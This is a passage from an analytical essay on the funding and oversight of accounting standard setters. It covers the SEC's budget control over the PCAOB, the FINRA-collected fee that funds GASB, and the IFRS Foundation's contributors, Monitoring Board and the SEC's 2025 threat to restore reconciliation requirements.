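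Christina Ho, a member of the PCAOB, gave better evidence than he did. She said at the December meeting that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that since 2018 the board had spent on average over 7% less than it budgeted each year. She thought the cut should have been deeper. George Botic, then the acting chairman, defended the cut as a continuation of savings already underway, because the PCAOB was spending 6% less than its 2025 budget. The cut is only 3.7% when measured against estimated 2025 spending, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

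Kara Stein also voted for the budget, but reminded her colleagues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the PCAOB to match private-sector pay, which she considered essential for regulating a complex profession. Francine McKenna, the Montclair State lecturer, told CFO Dive (2026) that "enforcement is what's really going to be squeezed" and that the budget was one of many measures being used to weaken the PCAOB as a regulator.

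The budget figures alone don't support McKenna's prediction. An organization that regularly left 7% of its money unspent can lose 9% of its budget without cutting much of its work. Fines had also fallen before the cut took effect. According to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, fines in auditing cases totaled $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but still above the average for 2020 to 2024.

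The new board's later actions give more support to her wider worry. In June 2026 it proposed to withdraw parts of a 2024 standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It adopted amendments to the standard in September. In August it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Logothetis has also said he will overhaul the inspection program.

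Other decisions fit this picture less well. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) includes five new specialized enforcement units and a proposal for permanent inspections of the audits of brokers and dealers, both from November. It is too early to tell whether inspectors will find fewer bad audits, or whether fewer will occur. But a smaller budget can't explain why the board proposed to drop a requirement on audit firms, because its SEC-appointed members could have made the same choice with a budget of $400 million.

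On November 19, 2026, the PCAOB adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, 3% less than in 2026 and 12% less than in 2025. The SEC still has to approve it. The board also adopted a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. Atkins had called for a new plan when he approved the 2026 budget, and the board organized its draft around a three-part framework borrowed from him (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*). The plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That focus could miss careless audits, which do no visible damage until the company gets into trouble. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron would have looked harmless by this test for years.

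Some outside check on the PCAOB's spending is clearly useful, since the board had been asking companies for more money than it needed. But approving the budget also let the SEC shape the board's plans. Because the SEC also had power over appointments, it is hard to know how much influence budget approval would give by itself. An agency that approved the total budget in public and had no part in choosing the board's members could have caught the overbudgeting with much less influence over the board's rules.

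### A fee on dealers instead of governments

States and cities publish financial statements mainly for taxpayers and bond investors. After a government financial crisis in the 1970s, state officials decided they needed an independent standard setter like FASB, and GASB began work in 1984. Attmore (2012), GASB's chairman at the time, told a House committee that every state government followed its standards.

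Organizations that had to follow GASB's standards used to fund it voluntarily. In Bond Case Briefs' *Dodd-Frank Rollback Could Hinder Funding of Accounting Standards Board* (2017), an FAF official called this a potential conflict of interest. Congress replaced the arrangement in Section 978 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis. The section lets the SEC order a national association of securities firms to collect a fee from its members and send it to the FAF. In 2011 the SEC ordered the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates brokers and dealers, to do this.

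FINRA collects the fee every three months from firms that trade municipal bonds, the bonds that states, cities and other public bodies issue:

*firm's quarterly fee = one quarter of the annual fee × (face value of the firm's municipal bond trades in the previous quarter ÷ face value of all member firms' trades)*

GASB's 2026 budget is $20.0 million. The FAF is paying $4.3 million of it from its reserve, which leaves $15.8 million for the dealers, or about $3.94 million each quarter. A firm with 10% of the trading owes about $394,000 for the quarter. Firms that would owe less than $25 pay nothing, and the others make up the difference. FINRA estimated in 2012 that the $25 threshold would exempt about 55% of firms.

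Dealers may pass the cost on to their customers. In its *2026 GASB Accounting Support Fee to Fund the Governmental Accounting Standards Board* (2026), FINRA put the cost at roughly half a cent per $1,000 of bonds, so an investor who bought $100,000 worth would pay around 50 cents.

Section 978 limits the SEC far more than Section 109 does. Under the U.S. Code's *Special powers of Commission*, the fee gives neither the SEC nor FINRA "direct or indirect oversight of the budget or technical agenda" of GASB. The FAF's trustees approve the budget, and FINRA must collect enough to fund it. So the SEC can't hold up GASB's money over a salary or an appointment, as it apparently did with FASB's in 2007.

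### Why dealers, and what they objected to

Charging governments directly would have been difficult. Section 978 leaves states free to keep setting their own accounting rules, and federal law restricts what the SEC can require of governments that issue bonds. Dealers were easier to charge because FINRA already regulated them and they already reported their trades.

Another argument for the new fee was that it would protect GASB's independence. Governments disliked some of GASB's proposals and could stop contributing. The Association of Government Accountants told the SEC that the fee would remove the risk of losing support over "an unpopular course of action", according to the Federal Register (2012). It also expected a "healthy segregation" for organizations that collected governments' contributions to GASB while commenting on its proposals. The association knew of no government whose decision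 to contribute had affected whether it followed the standards, so the danger was possible but undocumented.

The dealers' main lobby group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, called the fee an "unfair tax" because governments, investors, rating agencies and auditors benefited from GASB's work and would get a "free ride". It added that many local governments didn't follow the standards at all, and that dealers who had to fund GASB should at least have some certainty that governments would use them. The SEC replied that Section 978 allowed the fee to be charged only to FINRA's members, whoever else benefited, which settled the legal question but not the objection that the fee was unfair.

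The complaint about fairness is weaker if dealers pass the fee on to investors, who do use the statements. Associations of governors' budget officers, cities and counties feared that governments would end up paying too. FINRA refused to bar dealers from passing the fee on, but noted that a government's sale of new bonds to a dealer generally doesn't count toward the fee.

The dealers had a stronger point about control. The Bond Dealers of America, another of their associations, argued that "separating the authority to spend the money from the responsibility for collecting it" was bad policy. If GASB wasted money, neither the dealers nor the SEC could do anything about it. The Association of Government Accountants shared this concern until a FAF trustee described the foundation's own financial controls. Those controls may be enough for a body with a $20 million budget, but they would be harder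 to rely on for the PCAOB, which spends 18 times as much and was budgeting for more than it used.

The SEC could try to end GASB's fee, though it can't reduce the fee to influence a standard. The law says the SEC "may" require the fee, and FINRA told dealers that it had to collect the fee unless the SEC rescinded its order. Congress could also end the fee by repealing Section 978, and the FAF worried in 2017 that a planned rollback of Dodd-Frank might do so, but the fee survived. Dealers have a reason to support repeal, since they pay for rules they don't need, but they have little reason to care how a city must report its pension debts. A threat to GASB's funding is therefore less likely to come with a demand about a standard.

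The PCAOB also gets most of its money from organizations it doesn't regulate. This has kept audit firms from threatening to withdraw funding, but it did not protect the board from the SEC. Atkins could justify the cuts as relief for the companies that pay. GASB differs because Congress changed who pays and barred the SEC from using the payment to control GASB's budget.

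## The IFRS Foundation from 2001 to 2020, its trustees and its Monitoring Board

Congress could make companies pay for FASB and securities dealers pay for GASB because those companies and dealers are subject to its laws. No legislature has that power over all the companies that use the IASB's standards. The IASB's parent, the IFRS Foundation, therefore has to raise its money country by country, and each country is free to stop paying or to reject the standards.

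### Free riders and refusals

Countries can use international standards whether or not they help pay for them, so each has a reason to let others pay. Saudi Arabia and Nigeria stopped contributing in 2017, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking. The foundation could ask them to start again, but it had no power to make them pay.

Governments threaten the IASB more by refusing to adopt a standard than by refusing to pay. In 2002 the European Union decided that its listed companies would have to use the IASB's standards from 2005. Maystadt (2013), a special adviser to the European Commission, wrote in *Should IFRS Standards Be More "European"?* that the EU had chosen to renounce its sovereignty over accounting rules. The EU can still accept or reject each standard, or leave out part of one, but it can't rewrite the text. In 2005 its expert advisers, the European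 Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), recommended against adopting an IASB interpretation on pollution permits. The Commission never began adopting it, and the IASB withdrew it.

Many other countries have similar powers. Maystadt cites an IASB survey in which two thirds of 66 countries had a formal endorsement procedure. Most of those countries could reject, change or replace a standard, though they rarely did. The Federation of European Accountants argued that a yes-or-no vote could give the EU more influence than a right to amend. If the EU could rewrite a standard it disliked, the IASB would have less reason to listen to it first.

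### The design of 2001

The IASB's relationship with its trustees follows the model of FASB and the FAF, as CFO's *SEC, Others to Oversee Global Accounting* (2009) pointed out. The trustees of a private foundation, called the IASC Foundation until 2010, raised the money and appointed a board of 14 accounting experts, most of them full-time.

Unlike the FAF, the foundation had to satisfy many countries, so it filled most trustee seats by region. Of its 22 trustees in 2008, six came from Asia and Oceania, six from Europe and six from North America, while the other four could come from any region. A regional quota gives countries some reason to trust rules written abroad, but it doesn't screen out conflicts of interest. The IASC Foundation's press release *Trustees support IASB’s accelerated steps on the credit crisis* (2008) lists among the trustees Samuel DiPiazza, the chief executive of the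 audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and David Sidwell, a director of the Swiss bank UBS. It also lists the major accounting firms first among the foundation's funders.

Fewer than 200 companies and organizations were contributing to the foundation in 2006. Five years earlier, Enron's accounting chief had asked what access a gift would bring. According to an IASC Foundation paper, the foundation spent £16.1 million on standard setting in 2008, and contributions covered £12.7 million of that, or 79%. Publications and interest covered the rest. Donations had brought in less than a third of FASB's income in 2001, so the IASB depended on contributors far more than FASB had in its last years without a fee.

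### From donors to country schemes

In June 2006 the trustees agreed on four features for a new funding system, reproduced in the SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008):

- It should be broad-based, with support from the main participants in the world's capital markets, including official institutions.
- It should be compelling, with enough pressure on payers "to make free riding very difficult".
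- It should be open-ended, so that no payment depends on an action that would infringe the standard setter's independence.
- It should be country-specific, with each major economy paying in proportion to its gross domestic product and choosing its own way to raise the money.

The foundation expected £17.6 million in contributions for 2009. Under the last principle, a country that produced 5% of the paying economies' combined output would owe about £880,000.

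By late 2007 Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had replaced voluntary contributions with a levy or a national payment. In the United Kingdom, the accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, collected a levy from listed companies. The European Union pays a grant from its budget, which came to €4.6 million in 2017, or 16.5% of the foundation's funding. Contributions from the United States remained voluntary and fell by 25% in 2017.

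The Americas held 27% of the trustees' seats in 2017 and paid 6% of the contributions. The United States alone produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it paid far less than the trustees' formula implied. Country schemes spread the cost more widely but did not replace the old donors. The foundation expected the audit firms to supply 26% of its revenue in 2011.

A compulsory levy for the whole EU would have been hard to set up. Maystadt looked at one for EFRAG and reported that EFRAG would have to identify a service it provided to the companies that paid, or the levy would count as a tax and need the member states' unanimous approval. A levy for the IASB would probably have faced the same problem, because an accounting standard benefits everyone who reads company accounts.

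A levy also protects the foundation better than a grant does, because politicians decide on a grant again each year and may also vote on whether to adopt the standards. However, the national authority that collects the levy might stop passing the money on.

### The SEC drops its reconciliation requirement

The SEC had a separate source of influence over the IASB, because many foreign companies wanted to sell securities in the United States. Those that used the IASB's standards had to attach a reconciliation showing how their profit and net assets would differ under American rules. In December 2007 the SEC dropped this requirement for companies that followed the standards exactly as the IASB issued them.

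Companies that used a national or European variation still had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. European companies with American listings, of which Maystadt counted 89, therefore had a reason to oppose any EU changes to the standards. The SEC's decision thus partly offset the EU's power over the IASB.

In the roughly 125 comment letters the SEC received, several investors and other users of accounts worried that funding the IASB through voluntary contributions might harm at least the appearance of its independence. A few recalled that concentrated private donations had led Congress to create FASB's fee. The SEC agreed that the IASB's governance and ability to operate on its own were "significant considerations", but replied that the trustees were making progress toward "stable funding" and that encouraging this would do more good than keeping the reconciliation.

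The SEC was relying on a promise when it dropped the reconciliation requirement. The trustees had agreed on principles and a few countries had changed their schemes, but most of the stable funding did not yet exist. By dropping the requirement first, the SEC also gave up something it could have offered in return for the rest of the reform. Its main remaining threat was to bring the requirement back, a possibility its chairman raised in 2025 when warning about the foundation's finances.

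### The reclassification rule in October 2008

The IASB's main standard on financial instruments, IAS 39, required banks to put each asset into a category when they bought it. If a bank intended to trade an asset, it recorded the asset at fair value, so any fall in its price reduced the bank's profit, and the bank could not later move the asset out of the trading category. American rules allowed such moves in rare circumstances, and as markets collapsed in 2008, European governments complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage.

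Suppose a bank held bonds for trading that were worth €95 million on July 1 and €70 million at the end of September. It had to report a €25 million loss for the quarter. If it could instead treat the bonds as loans from July 1, it would report a loss only if there was evidence that the borrowers would not pay in full.

On October 3 the IASB announced that it would speed up its response to the crisis. The next day the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom said that accounting rules must not put European banks at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. EU finance ministers agreed on October 7 and wanted the rule change to apply to the third quarter, which had already ended.

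On October 9 the trustees met in Beijing and unanimously agreed that the IASB could suspend its due process, which normally gives the public time to comment. The IASB passed the amendments on October 13, according to Compliance Week's *IASB's Relaxed Fair Value Rules Relieve EU Banks*, and EFRAG recommended them to the European Commission a day later. In a statement carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione (2008), the Commission said the amendments fully achieved the ministers' objectives.

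The trustees justified the suspension by saying that the crisis was urgent and that companies using the two sets of standards needed a "level playing field". They insisted that they took no position on the technical content of standards, and that weakening the IASB's independence would undermine investors' confidence. They also warned that going beyond what European leaders had asked for would create a new unfairness.

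Their case had some merit, because the IASB was copying an option that American banks already had. But the trustees' claim to have taken no position on content is hard to accept, because they had publicly supported removing any difference from the American rule, and a deadline for doing so. They also agreed to skip the step at which investors could have objected. Even a two-week comment period, like the one FASB allowed the following spring, would have given investors a chance to respond, though the change might then have come too late for some banks' third-quarter reports.

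The trustees did not mention in their statement that the EU could leave out the part of the standard it disliked, as it had already done with another part of IAS 39, on hedge accounting. Doing so again would have moved the largest group of companies using international standards further away from those standards. The trustees may have thought that a hurried amendment would do less harm to the idea of a single world standard than another omission would.

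The audit firm Mazars looked at twelve European banks and found that eleven had used the change, avoiding €13.5 billion in losses (*Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*). They moved almost €111 billion of assets out of the trading category alone.

By the end of October, despite the concession, the Commission had asked for three more changes in time for the year-end accounts, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). One would have let banks reclassify assets that they had chosen to record at fair value.

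### How the Monitoring Board began

The plan for public authorities to oversee the trustees came before the October dispute. In November 2007 the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the world association of securities regulators, proposed a new monitoring body. They argued that a private foundation whose standards had spread to about 100 countries should answer to the authorities that protect investors.

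The events of October strengthened the case in two ways. People who thought politicians had bullied the IASB could hope that a formal body would replace emergency summits, while those who thought the IASB had been too slow to act wanted it to answer to someone. Charlie McCreevy, the EU's internal market commissioner, held the second view. In a speech carried by Mondo Visione, he said accounting was "far too important to be left solely to" accountants and that standard setters "must be fully accountable".

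The foundation created the Monitoring Board in January 2009. This completed a three-tier structure in which the IASB writes the standards, the trustees appoint and fund the IASB, and the Monitoring Board approves and oversees the trustees. Its first members were the European Commission, the SEC, Japan's Financial Services Agency and two IOSCO committees, one for emerging markets. The Basel Committee, which represents bank supervisors, could speak but not vote.

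McCreevy then declined to sign the Monitoring Board's founding documents. In July the Commission was still attending as an observer, and his office spoke of "reservations" about the IASB, according to Accountancy Age's *McCreevy's European omission* (2009). The Commission signed only at the end of the year, so for most of the Monitoring Board's first year, its rules against interfering with standards did not bind the authority that had pressed the IASB hardest.

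### What the Monitoring Board can and cannot do

A memorandum of understanding between the authorities and the trustees sets out the Monitoring Board's powers. The version in the Financial Services Agency of Japan's *Memorandum of Understanding to Strengthen the Institutional Framework* (2013) contains these rules:

| Subject | What the Monitoring Board may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
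| Trustees | Suggest names and approve or reject each candidate | Appoint someone the trustees have not proposed |
| Chair of the IASB | Agree on criteria and assess the shortlist | Make the final choice |
| Money | Review the funding arrangements and discuss the annual budget | Set or approve the budget |
| Agenda | Refer issues to the trustees and the IASB | Order the IASB to take up an issue |
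| Standards | Review the trustees' oversight of due process | Influence or challenge the IASB's decisions |

The Monitoring Board's power to refer issues to the IASB comes closest to giving it a say over the content of standards. If the IASB declines an issue, or can't resolve it in the time suggested, the trustees should press it to make all reasonable efforts. The IASB must then explain itself and show that taking up the issue would be inconsistent with its responsibilities under the foundation's constitution. This test is demanding, because a board can have good reasons to decline a request that its constitution would allow. But once the IASB has explained itself, the Monitoring Board can take no further steps.

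The ban on influencing standards is in a footnote and binds the members only when they act together as the Monitoring Board. The SEC can still decide which standards to accept in American filings, and the European Commission can still start or hold up the EU's adoption of a standard. The Monitoring Board gave public authorities a formal channel, and they kept the informal ones they had used in 2008.

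The Monitoring Board's strongest power is over appointments. Its charter requires decisions by consensus (IFRSF Monitoring Board, 2023), so a single member can apparently block a trustee. This protects the foundation from a majority that wants to fill it with allies, but it also lets one government keep out a candidate it finds too independent. The public can't easily tell whether this happens, because a candidate who expects an objection may never reach a vote.

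The Monitoring Board has few resources for routine oversight. It is not a legal entity and has no budget. The chair rotates every two years, and the authority that holds it provides the secretariat. The board's meeting with the trustees in April 2010 lasted just over an hour, though two and a half hours had been set aside, according to IAS Plus' *Notes from Monitoring Board meeting* (2010). Hans Hoogervorst, a Dutch regulator, chaired that meeting, and by 2013 he was chairman of the IASB. His move gave the IASB a leader who knew what regulators wanted, but it also put one of its overseers in charge of writing the standards.

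Either side can end the arrangement with 60 days' notice. The trustees could use this to escape an overbearing Monitoring Board, but they would lose much of their claim to be publicly accountable. The authorities could leave more easily, since they would still have their powers at home.

### Membership and the American seat

After a governance review in 2012, the Monitoring Board adopted criteria for membership and began to review its members against them. The charter's main criteria on accounting are that:

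- the member is a public authority responsible for the form and content of financial reporting;
- its jurisdiction requires or permits the IASB's standards, to the point that their use is prominent in its market, or has decided to reach that point within a reasonable time;
- the standards it applies are essentially the same as the IASB's;
- its market is a major one for raising capital;
- it contributes money to the IASB's work on a continuing basis;
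- it enforces accounting standards robustly.

The SEC easily meets the criteria on legal authority, market size and enforcement. It also does well on using the same standards, because it exempts foreign companies from a reconciliation only if they use the IASB's own version, whereas the EU has left out part of IAS 39.

The United States has difficulty meeting the second criterion, because it permits foreign companies to use the standards but requires its own to use FASB's. In 2007 the SEC observed that its rule would affect few issuers relative to the size of the American market, which is hard to reconcile with "prominence". The United States has not decided to change, and by 2013 Maystadt thought it clear that the country had no intention of adopting the standards in the foreseeable future.

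The United States meets the funding requirement only because the charter sets no minimum and does not require a compulsory scheme. Shrinking voluntary gifts can therefore count as a continuing contribution.

The other members could suspend the voting rights of a member that falls short, and later remove it by consensus. The SEC was still a full member in 2023. Reviewers may consider a member's progress toward meeting the criteria, but this hardly helps the SEC if the United States is not moving toward adoption. The better argument for keeping the SEC is that it lets foreign companies report under the IASB's standards in one of the world's largest capital markets, and expelling it could endanger both that acceptance and the American contributions. But this means the Monitoring Board's members tolerate a failure to meet the criteria when the member is important enough.

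### The conditions on the European grant

The European Commission sits on the Monitoring Board, has a role in adopting each standard and pays part of the foundation's budget. Michel Barnier, who succeeded McCreevy in 2010, said the EU might cut the IASB's funding unless the IASB put more representatives of banks, companies and regulators on its governing board (Accounting Today, *E.U. Threatens IASB Funding*). The Accountant reported that at his first Monitoring Board meeting he criticized the IASB's weak accountability to public authorities. Gerrit Zalm, the trustees' chairman, replied that the new Monitoring Board had dealt with this.

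Four years later the European Parliament also tried to use the grant as leverage. In March 2014, when the EU was supplying 17% of the foundation's budget, members debated renewing the grant. Some wanted the IASB to restore "prudence", or caution under uncertainty, a concept it had dropped from its framework in 2010. Sharon Bowles, who chaired the economic committee, said the Parliament had shown it had "the power to withhold funding". IPE, a magazine about pension investment, reported that the money would be conditional on the foundation meeting the Parliament's demands.

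The law that followed three weeks later was milder. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 258/2014* (2014) set aside €31.6 million for the foundation for 2014 to 2020, about €4.5 million a year. It required the foundation to protect its independence, spend the money efficiently and publish its other sources of funding, but it did not make payment depend on any change to a standard. Maystadt's report, published five months earlier, had not recommended such a condition either. It dealt mainly with EFRAG, though it suggested that the EU might test new standards for their effects on financial stability and economic development before adopting them.

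The regulation still let the EU keep pressuring the IASB. The Commission had to report every year on whether the standards took account of different business models and avoided "artificial short-term and volatility biases", and its later reports also had to cover prudence. Because the EU paid the grant one year at a time, politicians could read these reports before deciding on the next payment. The IASB therefore knew what its largest public funder wanted, even without an explicit condition on the grant.

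The IASB restored prudence to its framework in 2018. British insurers, fund managers and pension funds had also asked for this, so the change is weak evidence that the grant influenced the IASB. But it illustrates why a funder should avoid attaching opinions about accounting to its money, because even a sensible change then looks as if the funder paid for it.

The same regulation included a condition that protected the independence of another body, the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees international auditing standards. The board gets much of its money from the accountants' own federation. If the federation's share of its funding rose above two thirds in any year, the Commission had to propose capping the EU grant for that year at €300,000. This gave the board a reason to find other funders without controlling its decisions. But the cap was crude, since it would have cut public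 money just when the board depended most on accountants.

### Who is missing from the Monitoring Board

The first Monitoring Board represented securities regulators and a few rich markets, although far more countries used the standards. In 2010, Barnier told the board that the standard setter needed to cooperate more closely with users of accounts and with prudential regulators, who oversee the safety of banks and insurers. Securities regulators tend to want losses disclosed quickly, while bank supervisors also worry about how disclosure might affect a weak bank. The Basel Committee could raise that concern but had no vote.

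The Monitoring Board partly accepted the criticism. In 2012 it decided to add up to four members, mainly from large emerging markets, and two rotating seats, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Monitoring Board*. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2014 and China in 2016. IOSCO's two seats also give regulators from smaller markets an indirect voice. Leaving out bank supervisors is also defensible, because the accounts are meant mainly for investors, and supervisors can set their own capital rules if the accounts don't suit them.

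These replies don't help small countries that want their own seat. The criteria require a major capital market, so a country that applies every standard unchanged and pays its full share can still be ineligible. The United States votes on every trustee, even though its own companies don't use the standards.

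## The IFRS Foundation from 2021 to 2026, two boards and a search for lasting income

When the SEC dropped its reconciliation requirement in 2007, it relied on the trustees' progress toward "stable funding" for the IASB. The foundation still depended on voluntary contributions in 2021, when it announced a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes rules for what companies tell investors about climate change and other sustainability risks. No country had adopted the ISSB's standards yet, so it had no users to ask for money. The foundation sought funding from governments that wanted to host the new board and philanthropies that wanted it to succeed.

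### A second board on seed money

Seed funding pays for an organization's first years, until it finds regular income. The IFRS Foundation signed seed-funding agreements with parties in Canada, Germany, China and Japan, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The agreements include commitments about staff and activities in particular places, so the hosts were paying for skilled jobs at home as well as for standards. The ISSB has offices in Montreal, Frankfurt, Beijing and Tokyo, and at the end of 2025 half of its 12 members worked in Frankfurt.

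The foundation also took over several existing sustainability bodies and their staff. Its headcount rose from 160 in 2021 to 369 in 2024. That year it ran a deficit of £1.6 million, and the trustees began a reorganization. They cut 76 jobs and created some new ones, leaving 321 people at the end of 2025. They also decided to shrink each board from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. An ordinary member costs about £517,000 a year, including benefits and taxes, so eight fewer would save roughly £4.1 million a year.

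Lugo (2026) warned in *Outlook 2026* that smaller boards could mean fewer perspectives, more work for each member and slower standards. She noted that the IASB had more than 20 projects underway, while the ISSB had only four main ones. Andreas Barckow, then the IASB's chairman, was less worried about the workload. He wrote in the annual report that the IASB had finished around 20 major projects since 2022 and might soon have room for new ones. Both were writing too early to know what a board of ten would produce.

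### The 2025 accounts

The foundation's income in 2025 was £66.1 million. Contributors gave £39.6 million, and the foundation earned the other £26.5 million, mostly by licensing its standards. Contributors say which board their money is for, and the foundation reports each board's income separately.

| 2025 | IASB | ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions, including seed funding | £13.5 million | £14.3 million |
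| Philanthropies | £0.04 million | £6.6 million |
| Companies, audit firms and others | £2.6 million | £2.5 million |
| Licenses, publications and other earnings | £12.2 million | £14.4 million |
| Total income | £28.3 million | £37.8 million |
| Operating expenses | £29.6 million | £35.1 million |
| Surplus or deficit, after finance costs | −£1.4 million | +£2.5 million |

The first row seems to include money that national schemes collect from companies and audit firms, so it overstates how much governments themselves pay.

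The ISSB's finances look healthier than the IASB's only because £8.1 million of its income was seed funding, which was due to end in 2026. Without that money, the ISSB would have had a deficit of £5.6 million. The IASB's deficit is smaller but harder to attribute to a single cause. Its costs rise with inflation, while its contributors often pay the same amount each year. Lugo reported that some had reduced or stopped their payments, and that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions using the IASB's standards contributed.

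The foundation as a whole had a surplus of £1.3 million, partly for reasons that may not last. South Korea's contribution of £2.0 million covered two years because its 2024 payment arrived late. All 22 trustees waived their fees, which saved more than £600,000, and the managing director gave up much of his pay. The foundation also left jobs unfilled and postponed technology projects until 2026. But the reorganization cost £1.6 million, most of which should not recur.

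The foundation had £49.2 million in reserve, enough for about nine months of spending. It calculated that, even without spending cuts, it would run out of cash by June 2027 only if its income fell by 57%. Lugo's description of the funding threat as "existential" is therefore too strong for the near term. But the foundation ranks funding as its greatest risk, because reserves can't pay for a permanent gap between income and costs.

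### Names on the list of funders

The four largest audit firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, each gave $865,652 in 2025. Together they gave about £2.7 million, or 4% of the foundation's income and 7% of its contributions. Three other international firms brought the total to £3.4 million, or 5% of income. In 2011 the international firms were expected to supply 26%.

The fall is real, but 5% understates what the firms pay. National firms in the Big Four networks gave separately in Canada, Germany and South Korea. The foundation publishes only ranges for these gifts, but 12 of them were at least £100,000 each, which adds at least £1.2 million. The Big Four also pay yearly license fees. The foundation doesn't publish those amounts, so outsiders can't work out how much of the foundation's income depends on the four firms.

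The foundation's auditor, Grant Thornton UK, belongs to a network that donates to the foundation. Grant Thornton gave $315,000, nearly twice the £129,000 the foundation paid its auditor for all services. The auditor states that it meets the British ethical rules on independence, and a donor has less reason to fear losing a client than a firm that depends on the fee. But the arrangement would be easier to defend if the foundation hired an auditor whose network does not donate.

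Many reporting companies also pay. Deutsche Bank and Bank of America each gave at least £100,000. BASF, Siemens, Unilever, Philips and Alibaba each gave at least £50,000, and Pfizer and Cisco at least £25,000. Several Chinese state banks contribute through a system that China's finance ministry set up. These sums are small compared with the foundation's income, and no listed contributor gave more than about 5% of it. The largest disclosed payments came from Japan's Financial Accounting Standards Foundation, at £3.2 million, and the European Commission, at £2.6 million.

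Some trustees work for companies that fund the foundation. One trustee, Koushik Chatterjee, is the chief financial officer of Tata Steel, which gave £76,205 and was the only contributor listed for India. In 2025 the trustees also included executives of the Bank of Nova Scotia and South Korea's NongHyup Financial Group, each of which gave at least £100,000. The trustees can't decide the content of standards, but they appoint the people who do.

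Free riding also persists. Saudi Arabia, which stopped contributing in 2017, is paying again, but Nigeria is not listed as a contributor. In 2025 the trustees were still developing a "fair share" formula for jurisdictions, almost 20 years after they first agreed that each major economy should pay in proportion to its output.

Even the European Union's funding "has not kept pace with inflation", as Erkki Liikanen, the trustees' chairman, told the European Parliament in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter*, 2026). The Commission's £2.6 million in 2025 is about €3 million, compared with a grant of €4.6 million in 2017, though part of the 2025 payment may have fallen into another year.

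### The SEC chairman's warning

On September 10, 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told an OECD meeting in Paris that if the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", one of the reasons for the SEC's 2007 decision might no longer hold, and the SEC might have to review that decision. Atkins had voted for it as a commissioner. A reversal would make foreign companies that file with the SEC under international standards reconcile their accounts to American rules again. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* names Shell and Rio Tinto among these companies.

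He also objected to the foundation's newer work. In the passage reprinted in Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*, he said the second board must not distract the trustees from funding the first. He urged them to put financial accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues" and said accounting standards must not become "a backdoor to achieve political or social agendas".

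The foundation told Ho (2025, *Chair Paul Atkins*) in an emailed reply that investors and capital markets had asked for the ISSB. It said the two boards have separate funding and that neither board's standards impose requirements on the other's.

The accounts mostly support the foundation's position. The ISSB covered its own costs in 2025 and bore £12.5 million of central service costs, while the IASB bore £10.2 million. If the ISSB closed, the IASB might have to pay for more of those services. But these figures depend on how the foundation divides shared costs, and they can't show whether a company that now gives to the ISSB would otherwise have given more to the IASB. The trustees also have limited time to raise money for both boards.

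Atkins sits on the Monitoring Board, which may review the foundation's funding, so asking whether the IASB has enough money is part of his job. GRIP's *IFRS Foundation funding concerns central to Atkins’s OECD remarks*, an opinion article in a compliance publication, reads the speech as mainly a "prosaic" concern about solvency. The full Monitoring Board raised the same subject with the trustees in 2025 and asked for a sound and transparent financial model. Atkins did not ask the IASB to change any accounting standard.

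Atkins's request for stable funding was oversight, but his threat is harder to describe that way. The Monitoring Board can't close the American market to a set of standards, but the SEC can, and Atkins was speaking for the SEC. He turned the funding request into leverage by tying it to market access and to a complaint about the subject of another board's work, the ISSB's. The ban on influencing standards did not apply to his speech because it covers the Monitoring Board's members only when they act together.

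The threat could also make the IASB's finances worse. A reconciliation would cost foreign companies money and make international standards less useful to them, so they would have less reason to contribute. The threat might instead frighten European companies and governments into paying more, but they would be paying to satisfy the SEC. American payers could help directly by giving more. The Americas, including Canada and Brazil, provided only 10% of the IASB's contributions in 2025. American payers gave the two boards £3.7 million, but at least £1.65 million of it came from philanthropies, whose money goes almost entirely to the board Atkins objects to.

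There are reasonable arguments for requiring reconciliation that don't depend on funding. Dennis Beresford, FASB's former chairman, told Ho that American and international standards were no longer converging and that the SEC should seriously consider bringing the requirement back. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, said reconciliations used to show investors how far the two sets of standards differed in practice. If these are the reasons to restore the requirement, the SEC should do so even if the IASB is well funded.

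The SEC does not appear to have acted on the warning. In a summer 2026 review of the SEC's proposed rules, the law firm Torys (2026) wrote that most concerned domestic companies and that any similar changes for foreign companies were still undecided.

### Auditing standards and the auditors' money

In December 2025 Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the SEC, repeated Atkins's view that the foundation must not let its newer work distract it from funding the IASB. He said foreign companies listed in the United States were worth more than $14 trillion, and those using the IASB's standards made up about 75% of that, or over $10 trillion, so a break would be disruptive. He also wanted FASB and the IASB to work together more closely, which fits poorly with a threat to stop accepting accounts prepared under the IASB's standards alone.

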